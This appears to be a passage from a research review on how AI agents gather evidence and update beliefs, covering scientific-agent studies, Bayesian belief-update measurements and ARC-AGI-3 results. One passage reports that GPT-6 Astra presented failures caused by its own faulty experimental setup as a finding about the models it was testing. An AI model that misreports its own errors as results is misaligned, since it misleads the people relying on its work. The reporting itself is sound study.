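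Scientific agents usually have to work to obtain their evidence, which makes ignoring it harder to excuse. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, mostly required the agent to follow a procedure. Others required more investigation. In one, the agent had to identify the ions in a limited sample of a solution by adding reagents, measuring the pH and watching for precipitates.

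The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, label a sample of the transcripts. It read each transcript in short overlapping stretches and marked the steps where the agent formed a hypothesis, ran a test, gathered evidence, made a judgement, updated a belief or committed to a conclusion. It then linked related steps, such as a piece of evidence and the hypothesis it contradicted, and had to support every label and link with a quotation. The labels and links formed a graph of each agent's reasoning, which the researchers searched for predefined patterns.

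In 68 per cent of the transcripts, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 53 per cent it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and in 71 per cent it never updated a belief. A refutation led the agent to revise its view in only 26 per cent, and several independent tests bore on the same hypothesis in just 7 per cent.

The 68 per cent is the share of transcripts in which agents left evidence unused, not the share of evidence they ignored. An agent that never updates hasn't necessarily failed, because its first hypothesis may have been right. Agents left evidence unused most often in the procedural tasks (82 per cent of transcripts), where the best agents came close to the maximum score on some of the simpler versions. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents don't adapt their reasoning to the problem. The lower rate in the detective work, 60 per cent, suggests that they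 adapt a little, but it is still bad when the answer depends on combining several results.

The labels seem fairly reliable. On 25 transcripts, the model agreed with human annotators 95.7 per cent of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 92.6 per cent. But both the model and the humans judged only what the agent wrote, so a result the agent used without mentioning it would probably count as ignored.

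In another experiment in the study, which doesn't depend on the labels, the researchers started agents partway through an earlier successful run, with its actions and observations already in their context. In procedural tasks such as building a machine-learning pipeline, one or two successful steps were enough to improve the results. In the detective work, agents improved only when they received almost the whole run, so having good early evidence in their context was not enough.

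The researchers also found that the choice of harness accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the variation explained by their statistical model, against 41.4 per cent for the language model's reasoning ability. But they compared only two ordinary harnesses, and neither forced the agent through a cycle of hypothesis and test, as some newer protocols do. The percentages also come from tests of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, which newer models have superseded.

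### Agents that notice a change and keep their answer

Newer models still have a version of this problem. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested agents including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. Each question came with a dataset, which they edited in three ways. One edit shuffled and renamed entries but left the evidence intact, another removed the evidence for the correct answer, and a third reversed the evidence to favour a different option. They recalculated the relevant statistic for every edited file to confirm that the edit had worked.

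One question asked which gene had been used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The correct answer was PECAM1. After the researchers deleted that gene from the data, Opus 5.5 noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose it as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this "noticing without acting".

Three Claude models averaged 95 per cent accuracy with the original data, but still averaged 83 per cent with no data. When Zhang and Li removed the evidence, the agents reported in 35 per cent of runs that the data could not settle the question, but still gave the original answer in 84 per cent of those runs. When the researchers reversed the evidence, the agents switched to the newly supported option in 61 per cent of runs and kept the old answer in 30 per cent. Zhang and Li also calculated a stricter score, which counts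 a correct answer only if the agent also changes its answer or says the data are insufficient when the evidence is removed, and chooses the newly supported option when the evidence is reversed. On this measure, the average fell from 95 per cent to 41 per cent.

Keeping the old answer can be rational. The test offered no option for insufficient data, so an agent could reasonably choose by elimination. Strong background knowledge can also outweigh one strange dataset. Suppose a biologist puts the odds at 10,000 to 1 that PECAM1 marks these cells and PAX7 doesn't, and thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a file has the two genes swapped. By Bayes' rule, a file that favours PAX7 should reduce the odds to about 100 to 1, still in favour of PECAM1.

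A careful biologist would still mention the conflict, but in most runs where the agent kept its original answer, it did not. Background knowledge also doesn't explain why agents followed only 67 per cent of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cell types. When the edits removed the evidence, the agents' average stated confidence fell from 90 to 69 out of 100, even though the answer stayed the same. An unchanged answer is therefore a poor measure of belief inertia, which other researchers have studied by probing agents' beliefs directly.

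For the ten questions about particular genes, Zhang and Li also replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data then dropped from 87 to 27 per cent, close to guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed. Agents followed the reversed evidence in 93 per cent of runs, up from 58. They could evidently analyse the data well enough, but often relied on memory instead when the file contained familiar names. The effect is large for a change that left all the numbers intact, though the set of questions is small.

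### Opus 5.5 as an experimenter

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found that despite this record, Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts in research that depends on learning from results. Their benchmark consists of eight new AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or training a small language model. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent carries it out and reports the results. The model then designs the next experiment, repeating the process until it has used 40 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. The same coding agent ran experiments for 24 human experts, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task set the baseline.

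Jaffe and Sherburn measure how much computing time experts and models need to reach the same score. If the best expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Opus 5.5 could hardly have beaten the experts if its results never influenced its next experiment. That is hard to reconcile with the position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which argues that current agents explore by sampling from a fixed model and never update a model of their environment. The network weights are fixed during a task, but they hold only part of an agent's world model. The paper leaves open whether processing within the context could do some of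 this updating.

An agent can still score well on TasteVal without fully understanding its results, by trying sensible variations and keeping whichever scores best. Older models such as OpenAI's o1 typically did little more than adjust the settings of their first working solution. Newer ones go further, but Jaffe and Sherburn found that they were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest human runs began by measuring how much the score varied by chance, and later discarded any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was deciding how much to update on each result without knowing how much scores varied by chance.

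Models were also only moderately good at predicting the results of their experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave them the earlier experiments and scores from a run and asked them to predict the score of a later one, for 1,173 experiments. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. When Opus 5.0 was made to think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and criteria for stopping an experiment early. This variant was 1.38 times as efficient as the standard version, but the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is too wide to establish an improvement.

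### Why the results differ

Progress between model generations explains part of the contrast. On four of the TasteVal tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was 0.14 times as efficient as the experts, while its successor Opus 5.0 was 1.12 times as efficient. The agents that ignored planted solutions and laboratory results are from the earlier generation or older. But age can't explain all of it, since Opus 5.5 beat the experts on TasteVal and still kept its answers when Zhang and Li changed the evidence.

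The two tests differ in what the model already knows. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new tasks and kept them unpublished, so a model has no remembered answers to them. The biology questions had familiar answers. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names, the same agents followed the data nearly every time.

Whether the agent was looking for the evidence also matters. Every report in TasteVal gives results that the model has just requested, whereas an agent comes across a planted solution while searching for something else. An agent could be good at interpreting results it requested and still overlook evidence it didn't request.

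TasteVal also provides a clear score after nearly every experiment, which most research doesn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the human baseline still came from experts who could see their scores. But the drop fits the results when the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

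*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round, the two best models met 65 per cent of the grading criteria on average. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models it was testing too little room to write, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. GPT-6 Astra used the evidence but updated the wrong part of its world model, revising its beliefs about the tested models instead of its own experimental setup. TasteVal's scoring might miss a mistake like this, because it doesn't penalise a wrong explanation if the next experiment still scores higher.

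Other tests of open-ended research are consistent with this. *rTaste* (2026) reports that agents are better at taking the obvious next steps from a paper than at moving beyond it. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gains. These tests also require invention, so a poor result may not mean that the agent failed to use evidence.

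A more direct test would add accurate but unexpected information that the agent hadn't requested to a TasteVal report, such as a log line showing that a tenth of the training data had failed to load. If Opus 5.5 changed its next experiment because of it, the earlier findings that agents ignore evidence would mostly reflect the limits of older models. If it kept comparing scores, its efficiency would depend on someone else having checked that the scores were valid.

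## How far agents' beliefs move, measured against Bayes' rule

An agent's next action is a crude guide to how much an observation has changed its beliefs, because a large change can leave the best action the same and a tiny one can alter it. Several research groups have therefore measured agents' beliefs before and after an observation and compared the change with what Bayes' rule requires. They found that some agents barely change their beliefs after decisive evidence, while others change them sharply after weak evidence.

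### One observation, worked through

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had language models play a simple game for many rounds against the same opponent. In each round, both players choose action A or B at the same time. In one example, the opponent is either type 1, which plays A 28 per cent of the time, or type 2, which plays it 63 per cent of the time. The prompt gives these figures but not the opponent's type.

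If the model starts at even odds and the opponent plays A, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of type 2 by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. The probability of type 2 rises from 50 to 69 per cent. A second A raises it to 84 per cent. If the opponent then plays B, the probability falls to 72 per cent, because type 2 is about half as likely as type 1 to play B. Researchers usually express these updates as changes in the logarithm of the odds, which turns multiplication into addition. Every A adds 0.81 to the log-odds of type 2 and every B subtracts 0.67, whatever the model believed before.

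A language model's probability estimate can be far from the one Bayes' rule gives. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, what its opponent in two-player poker was likely to hold. Their Bayesian calculation gave a 66 per cent probability of a "trash" hand, while Llama's estimate was 17 per cent. In odds, that is about 2 to 1 in favour compared with 5 to 1 against. Closing that gap would take evidence about nine times as likely with a trash hand as without one.

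### Ways of measuring a belief

The easiest way to measure a model's belief is to ask it for a probability, which works even when the developer keeps the network's weights secret. But stated probabilities are coarse, so a small change in belief may not show up. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, collected about 13,000 forecasts from each of several models, and those that wrote their probabilities as text used fewer than 100 distinct values. The stated probability can also vary between samples when the evidence is the same, and it may have little to do with what drives the model's actions.

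A finer method is to measure the probability that the model assigns to particular words. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* applies it to the game Twenty Questions, tracking the log-probability of the correct answer from turn to turn. With 16 equally likely objects, a question that splits the set in half should double the probability of the right one, from 1/16 to 1/8. If all the replies are true, that probability should never fall. Alibaba's Qwen3 models struggled to update their beliefs even when the researchers controlled for the quality of the questions. They learned to do it with further training.

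This measure tracks only the probability the model gives the true answer, so it can't show how the model divides the rest among the wrong ones. It also depends on wording, because a model may lean towards "yes" whatever the question, or split its probability between synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch".

Researchers can also use a probe, a small, usually linear model trained to predict a fact about the environment from the language model's internal activations. These are the numbers the language model computes on the way to its next word. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the fact in some form. But the language model may never use that information, or the probe may compute the fact from the raw information in the prompt. To check for the second possibility, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on that raw information, including the past actions and the strategies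 or payoffs of the two possible types of opponent. It identified the opponent's type no better than chance, while the probe did much better, so the language model had apparently done some of the inference. The probes were also more accurate than the models' own statements in four out of five comparisons.

Probes need access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models. The probe's training also determines how confident its output is, so an update of the wrong size may come from the probe rather than the model.

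### Updates that shrink as evidence accumulates

For each round of the game, Sobotka and colleagues compared two quantities:

- observed update = log [b(1) / b(2)] after the opponent's action − log [b(1) / b(2)] before it
- required update = log [P(action | type 1) / P(action | type 2)]

Here b(1) and b(2) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two types, either in words or through a probe. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two updates across 800 games. It ignores the size of the updates, so an agent whose updates are all a tenth of what they should be still scores a perfect 1. The researchers therefore also fitted a line through the same points. Its slope is 1 when the updates are the right size, and would be 0.1 for that agent. Both numbers measure whether the belief changes as it should, not whether it is true.

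In the early rounds, Llama-3.1-70B's probed updates had a slope of about 1 against Bayes' rule. Later the slope fell below 1, and by round 10 the correlation was less than half its initial value. The correlation fell that far in only three turns in a multi-player poker game and in The Chameleon, a word game where players try to spot an impostor. Stated beliefs were less coherent than the probed ones from the start, and they also got worse. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason in writing before they answer, also stated less coherent beliefs over time, but the decline was slower.

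The history of such a game fits in a few lines of text, so a full context window can't be the cause. The models may be tracking the wrong summary of the evidence. Three As in five rounds make type 2 about 3 times as likely as type 1, but twelve As in twenty rounds make it about 80 times as likely. An agent that remembers only that the opponent plays A 60 per cent of the time will treat the two records alike. Each new action will also move that percentage less than the one before, as in the averaging filter described earlier, whereas Bayes' rule requires the same 0.81 for every A.

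Uneven memory may contribute too. In round 15, the opponent's first and latest actions were the easiest for probes to recover from Llama's activations, and those in the middle were the hardest.

### Beliefs that don't reach the action

An accurate belief doesn't help an agent that fails to act on it. Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama got only 34 per cent of the way from random play to the best possible play. They calculated that if Llama had always chosen the best action given its probed belief about the opponent, it would have gained 96 per cent of the remaining possible improvement.

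The study found that acting on the probed beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. This figure overstates the problem because it includes games where a model fell only slightly short, for example by picking the best action 99 times in 100. The conclusion still held when the researchers counted only each model's most likely action.

Some of the loss came from Llama's preference for the letter A. When A was the best action, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, B's probability was lower and varied widely. The preference stayed with the letter A after the researchers swapped the labels. Writing the probed belief into the prompt reduced this bias but didn't consistently raise payoffs. The researchers also pushed the models' activations directly towards a different belief about the opponent. In the matrix games, this moved play in the intended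 direction in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

Newer models have closed part of this gap. GPT-5.4 mini would have done better by acting on its own stated beliefs in only 8.5 per cent of games with two actions, but in 28 per cent of games with three. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* also reports a "knowing–doing" gap, in which models' moves don't match the reasoning they have just written.

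### Belief inertia

Each observation in the matrix game is only partial evidence, but agents can also fail to update when an observation is conclusive. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, describe an agent that saw a knife on a table, reasoned that it still had to find a knife, and went to search elsewhere. They collected 100 similar cases from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and measured when the wrong belief had formed.

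To do this, they added a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact to the agent's history and compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. They corrected for the model's general leaning by subtracting the same comparison with an empty history:

belief = [score(yes) − score(no)], given the history − [score(yes) − score(no)], given no history.

They then reversed the sign wherever the true answer was "no", so that a positive value always meant a correct belief.

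Before the agent chose its action, the value was near zero, so the agent had no firm opinion. After it chose, but before it saw the outcome, the value became strongly negative because the agent had formed a confident, false expectation. After the outcome, the value rose slightly but stayed negative. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia, an agent's failure to change a belief after an observation that contradicts it. In filter terms, the gain was close to zero when the observation was most reliable.

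The researchers chose these cases because the agent had visibly neglected the observation, so it's no surprise that the belief stayed wrong, and the cases can't show how often agents in general fail to update. The timing is more informative, because it suggests that the agent's prediction about its own action displaced the result, as if an agent turned a key, read that the door had stayed shut, and still believed it was open.

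Adding a correct description of the environment to the agent's history turned the average belief positive and raised the success rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents could reason well enough once their beliefs were right. However, the description may have included information the agent had not observed, which could explain some of the improvement.

In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that when an agent's beliefs drift from the true state, it often repeats itself or takes actions that give it no new information.

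### Estimate, verify, update

To address this, Wang and colleagues had agents keep a written belief state and revise it before choosing each action. The agent writes down what it expected its last action to do, compares that with what it observed, and rewrites the belief state to account for any mismatch. In the knife example, the agent would have to write that a knife is on the table before it could plan another search.

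The method helped on ALFWorld and on two other text benchmarks, VirtualHome and ScienceWorld. With DeepSeek V3.2, it raised success rates by four to eight percentage points when the agent otherwise acted without written reasoning. When the agent already reasoned before each action, in a standard format called ReAct, the gain was 0.7 to 3.1 points. For a capable model, much of the benefit may therefore come from reasoning at all, rather than from the method's particular steps.

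Small models that practised the steps during training gained more. After training on example runs, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 14 per cent of unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks without the method and 45 per cent with it. With reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make outputs that earn high rewards more likely, the same model's success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose from 71 to 79 per cent.

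In the method's published formula, the agent already has the new observation when it writes down its expectation, so it can fit the "prediction" to the outcome and find no mismatch. A harness could prevent this by collecting the prediction before running the action.

### Staying, updating and ignoring noise

An agent must also recognize when not to change its beliefs. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with BeliefTrack, a benchmark of two small tasks. In one, the model looks for a hidden rule about triples of numbers, and in the other, for the fault in an electrical circuit. After every turn, the model lists the possibilities still consistent with the evidence, and a program checks the list exactly.

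Suppose an agent is considering three rules for a triple of numbers: the numbers ascend, their sum exceeds 10, or their range is at most 5. If (3, 8, 1) breaks the hidden rule, the sum rule is out, because these numbers add up to 12. If (−1, 7, 8) obeys it, the range rule is out too, which leaves only the ascending rule. If the agent then learns that (3, 8, 1) obeyed the rule after all, the ascending rule is out, and the only rule that fits both triples is the sum rule, which the agent had already eliminated. An agent that had kept only its list of surviving rules couldn't make this update, because the update requires going back to the evidence.

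Xu and colleagues count three kinds of failure. A model fails to stay when its list is wrong after further evidence that does not change the correct list. It fails to update when its list is wrong after a correction, and it fails to isolate when irrelevant text causes it to miss an answer it would otherwise get right. Each test ran three times, and a model that failed any run failed the test. The table gives the failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B in per cent.

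| Failure | No help | Prompt explaining how to track beliefs | Reinforcement learning on the same task | Reinforcement learning on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: stay | 47 | 49 | 6 | 31 |
| Rules: update | 60 | 69 | 8 | 34 |
| Rules: isolate | 84 | 81 | 19 | 42 |
| Circuits: stay | 43 | 47 | 12 | 20 |
| Circuits: update | 63 | 64 | 16 | 21 |
| Circuits: isolate | 95 | 81 | 16 | 35 |

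The prompt told the model to keep a list of valid evidence, recheck every candidate and ignore everything else, but for this model it did more harm than good in four of the six tests. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B, failed 97 to 99 per cent of the tests without the prompt, which cut its rate of failing to stay in the circuit task to 48 per cent. These high rates overstate how often updating went wrong, because a model that never worked out the right list also counts as failing to stay.

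Reinforcement learning worked far better. The reward was the number of possibilities on both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number on either list. The training cut failures by 70.9 per cent on average across both models and both tasks. Failures fell by about 86 per cent on the task that a model had trained on and by 55 per cent on the other one. The training examples contained no irrelevant text, yet the trained models became much better at ignoring it. Without training, models were most vulnerable to text that invoked an authority, more so than to flattery or time pressure.

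Xu and colleagues also found that an untrained model sometimes ranked a correct possibility first but left it off its list. This resembles the gap between probed and stated beliefs. In another experiment, they averaged the difference between the trained and untrained models' activations in cases where only the trained model was right, then added that average to the untrained model's activations. This cut failures by 49 to 92 per cent in the rule task, but only by 13 to 24 per cent in the circuit task. Training had evidently changed something fairly simple in the rule task, while most of what the model learned in the circuit task was harder to transfer this way.

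Larger models have the same problem. In a pilot test on 135 rule problems with irrelevant text, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had error rates of 20 to 47 per cent.

### Overreaction

Ilanyan and Jain found that Llama's poker beliefs changed three to six times as much as they should have, and that the correlation between these changes and the ones Bayes' rule required was only about 0.06. They also describe this as belief inertia, because Llama's beliefs stayed closer to the odds from the cards alone than to the odds that took the opponent's bets into account. But the difference was small, and the beliefs did change, by about the same amount whatever the evidence.

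Igoe and colleagues found overreaction in newer models as well. They built 96,000 problems from published biology data. Each problem contains a hypothesis, for example that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain kind of cancer cell, and up to 16 results from other experiments. To study updating, they had models state the probability that the hypothesis was true before seeing any results and again after each one.

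Nobody knows the exact likelihoods in such problems, so the researchers checked the updates against whether the hypotheses turned out to be true. If a model's updates double the odds of some hypotheses, those hypotheses should turn out to be true at twice the odds of hypotheses whose updates were near zero. The researchers summarised the match as a slope. A slope below 1 means that updates are too large, the opposite of what it means in the matrix games.

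Every model had a slope below 1, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026. The lowest was 0.13, for a Qwen3 model answering without written reasoning, which means its updates were about eight times too large. At that rate, the single A that should raise the probability of a type 2 opponent from 50 to 69 per cent would raise it above 99 per cent. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better and were fairly good at ranking true hypotheses above false ones, but by the usual measure of squared error, their probabilities were not significantly better than answering 50 per cent every time.

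Igoe and colleagues point out that random variation in the models' answers exaggerates the overreaction, because it adds movement unrelated to the evidence. This variation can't explain all of the overreaction, because one of the models they trained gives the same answer every time and still had a slope of 0.41.

The calculation also leaves out every update of exactly zero. A model that ignored half of the results and overreacted to the others would therefore appear only to overreact. The best slope, 0.89, came from a version of Qwen3 that the researchers trained with a reward for accurate probabilities. That model left its probability unchanged 68 per cent of the time, so the slope describes only about a third of its updates. Many of those zero updates may be correct, since the problems deliberately include irrelevant results.

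### What decides the direction

An update of roughly fixed size, like Llama's in poker, would produce both overreaction and underreaction. An agent that always moved from 50 to 73 per cent would overreact tenfold to a clue that is only 1.1 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. After a picture from the smart-home camera, which is right 95 per cent of the time, the agent would make only a third of the required update. This fits the broad pattern that models overreact to loosely related biology results and underreact to a knife in plain view. It doesn't fit the early rounds of the matrix game, where the same Llama model made updates of about the right size.

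The prompt in that game gave the probability of each action for each type of opponent. In poker, the model had to estimate how often a player with a bad hand would bet, and in the biology problems, how well a result in one cell line predicts results in another. Llama may combine likelihoods reasonably well but estimate them poorly. The two studies also measured its beliefs differently, one with a probe and the other by asking it, so the comparison between them is imperfect.

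Updating errors also depend on timing. The matrix-game updates became too small only as evidence accumulated, and in BeliefTrack, untrained models failed more often with more redundant turns or a later correction. An agent's own expectations may also interfere with updating on new evidence, as they did in the household tasks. No study has varied the strength of the evidence, its timing and the agent's prior expectation separately in the same model, so their relative importance is unknown.

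Training can change the size of an agent's updates, but it doesn't automatically teach the agent to use its better beliefs. When Igoe and colleagues asked their trained Qwen3 model to choose the next experiment, it did no better than other models. It did better only when a separate calculation used its beliefs to find the experiment that would reduce uncertainty most. The first experiment chosen this way yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best choice by a prompted frontier model.

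Some benefits of training also carry over to new fields better than others. Igoe and colleagues trained models on two of three fields of biology and tested them on the third. The models' probabilities stayed well calibrated, perhaps because exactly half the hypotheses were true in every field. But the models lost much of their ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones, because they hadn't learned what counts as good evidence in the new field.

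## Learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment

In most of the belief tests above, the agent already knew the possible explanations, such as two types of opponent, and only had to choose between them. In an unfamiliar environment, an agent has to think of the possible rules itself, often from only a few outcomes. The main test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. In May 2026 the leading models could hardly play them, but by September one model usually needed fewer moves than a typical human player.

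### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark's 135 games. 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private for a competition. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes a move or clicks on a cell, and the game then waits for the next move. The player is not told what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, so the player can rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and collide.

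Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine them with new ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, because brute force can win some games like these. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports on a competition with an early version of the benchmark, won by a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen. It completed 18 levels but needed about 256,000 actions. Language-model agents completed five levels at most.

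For each completed level, the score is

min(1.15, h / a)²,

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent. One that takes five times as many, the point at which the foundation stops a run to save money, gets 4 per cent. Thinking between actions is free. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a six-level game, an agent that never gets past the first level therefore scores at most 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. A score below 1 per cent doesn't mean that the agent learned less than 1 per cent of the rules.

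To set the human baseline, ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. *VISTA* (2026) gives the time limit as 30 minutes per game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished it, so its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that some people solved each one. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

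### Three ways to misread a game

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two leading models of the time, along with the reasoning they wrote as they played. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on the semi-private games and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, but the analysis used the public games. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. It described three common failures and said the first was the most common, but gave no counts.

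In that first failure, a model correctly saw what an action did but couldn't turn this into a useful rule. In the game cd82, the player has to reproduce a target picture by rotating a container and dipping it in paint. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 knew that one key rotated the container, and by the sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. It never worked out that it should rotate the container into the right position before dipping it. In cn04, Opus 4.7 found at step 23 that it could make progress by rotating a shape and then placing it. But it then wrongly tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was following meaningless signs of progress in the top row.

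ARC Prize calls this "True Local Effect, False World Model". In the game cd82, though, both of Opus's observations were correct rules about the game's dynamics. They were of little use because Opus hadn't worked out the game's goal, which an agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to infer from the screen along with the dynamics.

The second failure was to mistake an unfamiliar game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 took cd82 for a falling-sand simulation or for Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading colours. It took ls20 for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. In ls20 the player actually has to carry a symbol across a map and transform it until it matches the goal. Other runs contained similar mistakes involving Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong.

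Agents need some prior expectations, because nobody can infer a rule from three or four frames without them. But the models imported a whole set of rules from Breakout because of one visual resemblance, then used their actions to test moves that made sense only in that game. Familiar gene names misled Zhang and Li's biology agents in much the same way.

In the third failure, a model won a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. This theory was good enough to complete that level. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus now believed that it should "click each target to fill it", and it never recovered.

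By Bayes' rule, the win should hardly have changed Opus's confidence in the teleporting theory, because the same moves would also have won under the correct theory. To tell the theories apart, Opus needed to make a move for which they predicted different results, even if winning didn't require it. Agents make the same mistake in software when they treat a passed test as proof that the code is correct.

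ARC Prize also lists the game ar25 under this failure, but that case looks different because Opus had the right theory and then lost it. Opus recognised by step 4 that objects moved as mirror images, and at step 227, in level 2, it discovered that the mirror's axis could move. It then started inventing rules about punching holes.

### Committing to a wrong theory or to none

ARC Prize also found that Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory and acted on it. This worked well in ar25, where it recognised the mirror almost at once, but badly in cn04, where it clicked around in pursuit of a timer that didn't exist. GPT-5.5 produced more ideas and was more likely to state the right one, but it rarely made a plan based on it. In ar25 it named the mirror effect, then went back to considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59 it correctly identified two target outlines and a second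 character that it could switch to, but never committed to that interpretation.

ARC Prize describes this as wrong compression by Opus and a failure to compress by GPT-5.5. Wrong compression is probably easier to correct, because a definite theory predicts the next frame. If the theory is wrong, it eventually produces a prediction error, although the agent still has to notice it. In principle, an agent can also keep five theories and reweight them after every move, as a bank of Kalman filters does, but only if each theory gives a probability for the next observation. "This may be something like Frogger" is too vague to give one.

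The contrast between the models is less certain than it looks. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize analysed runs in a separate mode that encouraged it to describe how it was interpreting the game. This repeated prompting may well have led it to offer more interpretations. The harness also had a problem that affected what GPT-5.5 could remember.

### What the harness let the model remember

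OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to GPT-5.5, had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. They found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the limit left room for about 40 frames.

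OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier conversation. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, accepted such general-purpose settings as fair but warned of "a potential parity issue" when providers use different ones (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

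This suggests another explanation for some of the May findings. GPT-5.5 kept trying to identify what kind of game it was playing, as might be expected of a model that loses its reasoning after every move. If the harness limited Opus's history in the same way, nearly all of the earlier frames were gone by step 227 of ar25, which could explain how Opus lost the mirror rule. A limited history can't explain cd82, where the two facts that Opus failed to combine were only a few moves old.

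### From 0.43 to 99.9 per cent

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly over the summer. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent in June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2 per cent in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's new flagship with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran both on the semi-private games at six reasoning settings.

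| Reasoning effort | Score with chosen notes (Standard) | Score with preserved reasoning (Provider Adapter) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
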